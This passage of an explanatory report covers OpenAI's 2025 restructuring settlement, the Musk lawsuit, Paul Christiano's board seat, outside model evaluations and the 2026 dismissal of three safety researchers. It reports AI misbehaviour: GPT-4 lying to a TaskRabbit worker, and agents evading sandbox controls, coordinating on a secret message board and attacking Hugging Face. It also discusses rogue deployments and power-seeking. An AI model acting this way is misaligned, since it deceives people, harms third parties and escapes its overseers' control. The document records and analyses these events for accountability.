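OpenAI was less welcoming to critics it had not chosen. In its defence against Musk, it subpoenaed several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, for internal messages about their organising, their funding and any links to him. Ross called the subpoenas "distressing".

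### The settlement of October 2025

Both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring in late October 2025, after extracting what Not For Private Gain counted as 20 concessions. The group compared the result with the two earlier arrangements:

| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | Nonprofit's directors | Company's own directors | Company directors appointed by the nonprofit |
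| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Nonprofit's control of artificial general intelligence | Yes | No | No, apart from its safety powers |
| Attorneys general's oversight of the business | Yes, through the nonprofit | Almost none | Yes, through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the signed conditions |

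The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group. The Foundation held a 26% stake worth $130 billion, which puts the value of the whole company at $500 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

The Foundation's warrant is a right to receive more shares in 15 years if the share price has by then risen more than tenfold. That requires average growth of

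10^(1/15) − 1 ≈ 16.6%

a year. The further the price rises above that mark, the more shares the Foundation gets. Not For Private Gain worried that this gives the charity a reason to prefer speed when the public might be better off with caution. The warrant partly replaces the Foundation's claim to profits above the caps, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares are at stake or what the caps were, so outsiders can't tell whether the exchange was fair. The attorneys general could examine figures that the public couldn't, and Bonta accepted the deal on the condition that it was financially fair to the nonprofit.

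The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains OpenAI's detailed promises to the state. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety and security committee can order the company to reduce a risk or stop a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings.

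Unlike the safety agreement Google signed with DeepMind in 2014, OpenAI's promises to California are public, and the attorney general can enforce them. OpenAI and the attorney general must both consent in writing to end the memorandum, and a court in San Francisco would settle any dispute about it.

OpenAI must also make members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company staff available every quarter. It cannot end this contact whenever it likes, as it can with a friendly adviser.

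The Foundation has to give Bonta's office at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of four changes:

- a change in who controls the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a reduction in the Foundation's right to appoint directors, or in its other special rights
- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California

A notice that leaves out required information doesn't count, so OpenAI cannot start the notice period with a vague letter. Bonta can hire experts to study a proposal and charge the Foundation for them. But he has no veto, and if he objected, he would have to talk the directors out of it or go to court. Three weeks is enough time to ask a judge to intervene, but not much time to understand a transaction worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

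The headquarters clause shows that California had interests besides safety. The memorandum opens with several paragraphs about jobs, tax revenue and OpenAI's commitment to its home state. Bonta may have accepted weaker terms because the company could threaten to leave, but there is no direct evidence that it made such a threat.

The settlement's main weakness is that nearly the same people govern both organisations. When it took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the Foundation wanted to dismiss the company's directors for neglecting safety, most of its own directors would have to vote themselves off the company's board. OpenAI said the overlap would avoid "fragmented governance", and *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) argued that a more successful company would leave the charity with more to give away. Both points are reasonable when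 the mission and commercial interests align, but the safety committee exists for cases where they conflict. Three of its four members at the time were also company directors, and Not For Private Gain doubted that a few part-time directors could supervise thousands of employees without their own staff.

Other shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. OpenAI's charter is now officially a guide to how the company pursues its mission. But the charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain said it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

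Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan but still contrary to OpenAI's mission, which seems right. The attorneys general saved a great deal that the December 2024 plan would have given up, but compared with the structure OpenAI had promised its early staff and donors, the public lost its claim to the largest profits and the nonprofit lost day-to-day authority over the business. The most demanding concession was the power to stop a release, which places no burden on OpenAI until the committee uses it.

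### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

Musk sued to undo much more of the restructuring. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of unjustly enriching themselves and of breaking a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donations for the purpose they were given for. He accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted a judge to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company and make the defendants pay up to $150 billion to the Foundation.

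The jury in Oakland rejected the case on 18 May 2026 after deliberating for less than two hours. All nine jurors thought Musk had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so they never decided whether these accusations were true. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and filed in 2024, so the two sides disputed when the three years began. OpenAI argued that he had waited too long, because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. According to the Daily Journal, Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until a 2023 investment removed the caps on profits. The judge had twice refused to end the case on this ground before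 trial, because the two sides disagreed about the facts and she wanted a jury to settle them.

The jury left several more important questions open. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers said Musk had given his $38 million without conditions, so he had no trust to enforce. Musk's lawyers said OpenAI had turned the nonprofit into a shell by moving its staff and inventions into the business. The jury did not decide between these arguments or consider whether the 2025 settlement protects the public well enough. Neither attorney general was a party to the case.

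Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal would be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact. Gonzalez Rogers said so much evidence supported this jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

His suit also shows the risk to donors of relying on a founder's word. Although he was a co-founder and former director, he spent much of the trial arguing about what he had been promised and when he knew that OpenAI had broken the promise. The attorneys general didn't need to show that Altman had promised them anything, because their authority came from OpenAI's legal status as a charity. They used that authority before the restructuring was complete.

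### Paul Christiano's seat

The settlement also gave OpenAI a year to have two directors, Kolter and one other, who sat only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who had led its alignment research from 2017 to 2021. He joined the safety and security committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

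This is the clearest case of legal power and personal trust working together. There is no sign that OpenAI would have created the position without the attorneys general. In July it had added two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, as it prepared for a possible stock market listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Each sits on both boards. The attorneys general had not required an expert on AI risk, so OpenAI could have chosen a third banker. Instead it chose a former colleague who believed AI might kill most people, and the OpenAI Foundation praised him as an independent voice.

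Public pressure probably also influenced the choice. That summer, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta's office was investigating, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to appoint somebody safety researchers respected.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He warned against reading the figures precisely, and offered them only to show roughly how big he thought the problem was.

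Christiano's reasoning starts with AI that can do AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate this work within 18 months, while Christiano thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Automated researchers could then build better ones, and he thought the next six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Companies also train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power, resist human control and hide what they had done. Christiano thought recent incidents showed that this danger was no longer just theoretical. If companies built superintelligent systems without much better alignment, he expected people to lose control of them permanently.

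He did not think OpenAI, or the industry, was on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", by improving its safeguards, sharing evidence about risks and slowing down when necessary. He also wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they could verify. He clearly wanted to avoid the implied endorsement that Ben Hoffman had seen in Open Philanthropy's board seat, though many people will notice his name on the board without reading his statement.

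Christiano has more leverage than Holden Karnofsky did because he sits on a committee with written authority to stop a release, and officials can ask the Foundation how it uses that authority. But he still needs other directors to agree with him. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the settlement, notes that only two of the Foundation's eleven directors are not also on the company's board. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Two directors can ask awkward questions and record their objections, but they need four more votes for a majority.

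OpenAI could have further reduced the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's. California's text refers to "at least one current" Foundation director serving only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to that role. This suggested that an existing director would leave the company's board. OpenAI instead added a new person and left everyone else in place. Even the critics accept that this satisfied the requirement, but nine people still sit on both boards.

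*OpenAI Report Card* also lists directors' outside interests, many of which became public through Musk's lawsuit. About two months after the settlement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo held shares. D'Angelo was an original member of the safety committee and counts as an independent director, though OpenAI's board decides for itself which of its members are independent. His shares do not prove that he put his own financial interests first.

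The appointment also limited Christiano's work for the US government. He remained an adviser at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, but had to withdraw from all the center's model evaluations and anything else involving OpenAI. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies were hiring officials to influence regulation.

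His influence could also end before the legal requirement that created his seat does. The attorneys general required a director who stays off the company's board, and the Foundation could meet that requirement by replacing him with someone who doesn't worry about AI.

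## Outside testing by invitation, and the 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Unlike the attorneys general, researchers who test AI models for dangerous abilities had no legal authority over OpenAI, and they could study an unreleased model only if a lab invited them in. Several labs repeatedly invited them, even after the testers had criticised them in public. This is the best evidence that a trusting relationship with the labs produced something valuable.

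### From ARC to METR

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, or ARC, after he left OpenAI in 2021. Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, led its model-testing team. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave the team early versions to check whether the model could acquire money, copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. In one test, GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight.

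ARC concluded that the versions it tested were not effective at copying themselves and surviving without help. But it could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, and it never tested the final version. OpenAI gave up little by agreeing to the test, since ARC had no power to delay the release. Dealing with former colleagues probably also made OpenAI more willing to agree.

Barnes's team became a separate nonprofit, METR, in December 2023, and outside testing became more common. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that METR, Apollo Research and other testers had received early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates. This fixed one weakness of the GPT-4 test. Time remained a problem, because some outside reviewers got less than a week before a release, while others got more than 20 working days. With longer access, testers can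 design experiments for a particular model and repeat them, but the lab has to spare staff to help and may have to postpone its launch.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR later began to examine labs' safety arguments as well as their models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the full and the redacted drafts of a report on whether its models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk very low but not negligible. With both drafts, METR could judge whether the passages redacted from the public version mattered.

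Anthropic shared another unredacted report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and then a revised version received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match. The review may well have prompted some of the changes, though Anthropic could have made them anyway.

That May, METR (2026) was much more critical of how Anthropic had assessed the danger of AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could make research much faster well before it could do all of the work.

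For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies provided their most capable internal models and those models' raw chain of thought. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. Outsiders could hardly have concluded this from public models alone. But each company decided which of its private information METR could publish.

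On 5 November METR again addressed Anthropic's use of AI in research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up the development of its models. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessment raised concern that the leading companies were close to having AI build more powerful models on its own, and some people in the field called for new regulation.

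These reviews somewhat embarrassed Anthropic, and a company that wanted only praise would have stopped inviting METR after May. But METR could not make Anthropic change its plans, and nothing in its published findings required the company to slow down.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI had a much more urgent reason to invite outsiders. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), during a test of their hacking ability, its models got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Agents that were supposed to work separately had set up a secret message board and shared what they learned. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July and later called the incident a "warning shot".

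METR then publicly urged AI companies to record such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, as The Decoder reported. On 29 July OpenAI let in METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control. Their findings appeared a month later in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reported that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

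The visit was supposed to last two days. After the investigators raised questions in a first private report, OpenAI invited them back for two more. In a second report they said their data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. METR thought this made its work much stronger. The investigators had no right to this material, but they could tell the public if it was missing, which gave OpenAI a reason to provide it.

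Six days was still very little time. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, all of them extremely long. If three people had tried to read them all on site, each would have had to get through

1,300 ÷ (3 × 6) ≈ 72

a day. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and warned that these agents were often unreliable.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, although almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's own investigation and planned remedies. METR could therefore study what the agents had done, but not some of the most important questions about management, including why OpenAI had failed to act on an early warning. By OpenAI's own account, an internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden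 internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July did not grasp the significance of these findings.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. The investigators had included more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private report, and OpenAI let them publish 30, so they paraphrased some of the others. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its experiments.

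In an unusually frank footnote, METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders after future incidents. Knowing this had affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but METR stood by its conclusions. Max Daniel had worried about this pressure on people who depend on a lab's goodwill, and a tester that needs to be invited back cannot entirely avoid it.

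Other researchers soon found nearly 20,000 posts, not covered by METR, that OpenAI's agents had made on an abandoned German website. On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked Altman about these posts and about a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and limited it to a week of data. The audit formally covered a longer period, but nearly all of METR's transcripts came from the last week, so the criticism was largely fair.

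### Altman's promise of employee-like access

On 12 September Altman promised that independent evaluators would have ongoing, "employee-like" access to OpenAI. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge, so refusing would have made OpenAI look less open than its main competitor. Blumenthal had also written to Altman three days before the promise to argue for compulsory audits. Years of cooperation had given OpenAI testers it could trust, but competition and the threat of regulation probably influenced the timing more.

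Keeping the promise could cause problems for the lab. An employee can read internal discussions, ask colleagues awkward questions and follow up on anything unexpected. An evaluator who could do the same might discover that a team had skipped a safety test, even if nobody had thought to include that test in the evaluator's assignment.

Researchers quickly tried to specify what the labs had agreed to. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported on a letter, backed by Geoffrey Hinton, that set out conditions for placing evaluators inside both companies. On 21 September GovAI, the research centre Allan Dafoe used to direct, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The paper recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear process for escalating disputes. It suggested that evaluators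 start with how companies monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned.

The next day OpenAI published its own priorities and principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of them was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes good sense for a security flaw that hackers could exploit. It is harder to justify for a finding about poor management, because a delay would let OpenAI present the problem as solved when the public first heard of it.

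### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

Less than three weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with outsiders. Unlike the Superalignment staff who resigned in 2024, they did not leave by choice. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company told the Wall Street Journal the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information".

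Tomek Korbak had worked on monitorability, or how well people can detect what a model is doing, especially by reading its chain of thought. He was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, was trying to get several labs to agree not to build models that people could not monitor. Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

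Wang had also coined the term "pacing", which a petition called Pacing the Frontier made popular. OpenAI had used the word too that August, when it wrote of "pacing capabilities when needed" so that safeguards could keep up. 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition, so the concern was common inside the company, but signing did not commit them to resign if a colleague lost their job.

The three gave their side on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Foundation's safety and security committee, which Christiano had joined a month earlier. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni urged the company to keep its promise to give outside evaluators access.

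They wrote that they had acted within the norms of their jobs, and they answered the accusations one by one:

- **Korbak** had tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they stood, during an investigation without precedent for which the company was still writing its rules. He later said that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, without giving details.
- **Balesni** had discussed his work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
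- **Wang** had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked for the access to end when she no longer needed it, but the IT department did not remove it. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

They also denied giving The Information, a technology news site, a story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said the story had damaged their efforts to get labs to agree on limits. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but wrote that OpenAI had never raised it with them.

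OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called the researchers' conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Balesni believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

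The two sides disagree most directly about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say some were still being written. The company did not publicly identify the information involved or the policy it believed each person had violated. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company could have good reasons to protect.

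The researchers' account is more detailed, and OpenAI could check much of it against emails and IT requests. But the researchers have an interest in presenting their conduct favourably, and a document can still be confidential after its author has removed the parts he considers sensitive. The public evidence suggests that at least Korbak and Balesni thought their jobs required the kind of contact that OpenAI later objected to, but it does not settle whether OpenAI punished the researchers for their views.

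### Permission that nobody had written down

An outside investigator reading a company's transcripts needs someone to explain how the company selected them, what is missing and what an odd result might mean. Korbak's job was to answer such questions for METR, and almost any useful answer could include something OpenAI had not made public.

An employee with a written agreement on what they may share can point to it when a manager objects. An informal understanding offers much less protection, because managers can tolerate a conversation one month and treat it as misconduct the next. The researchers feared that their former colleagues would now have to guess where the limits were, and they asked OpenAI to set out how staff could work with outside safety groups.

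The three had little legal protection. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Nolan, explained that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise concerns internally, but generally not those who disclose information to private groups or the press. METR is a private group, even when a lab has invited it to investigate. Bullock thought disclosures to outside safety organisations probably should not be legally protected, though he did not conclude that OpenAI had been right to dismiss the three.

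His view has a serious case behind it, because if the law protected anything an employee gave to a safety organisation, a lab could lose control of its secrets to groups with weak security or ties to a competitor. A narrower rule could avoid this by protecting employees who answer questions from a company-approved evaluator, on an agreed subject and through secure channels. OpenAI could have written such a rule when it first invited METR in.

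### The access OpenAI gave

OpenAI continued outside testing after the dismissals, though the three had feared it might not. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the work and considered the organisations credible choices, but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

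| Organisation | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, starting in early December |
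| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

The assessors have much more access than ARC had in 2023. They can study models during training, and some will see internal records that outside testers have rarely seen. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) also stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what it could not examine.

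But the assessors will have less access to the company than employees do. NPR reported that if an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak lacked written rules like these, but they restrict informal contact more than they protect it.

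Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a team ignored a warning, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no other evidence, Apollo cannot publish the engineer's account. It can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include the most capable ones. But it will give its complete findings to the Foundation's safety and security committee and can take disputes there. The committee has the legal power to stop a release, so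 it could act on unpublished evidence.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Short pilots are a sensible way to find security problems before giving outsiders wider access. Korbak, however, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling a different set of commitments, the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

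As of early December 2026, OpenAI had not provided the access Altman promised. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the first pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the terms.
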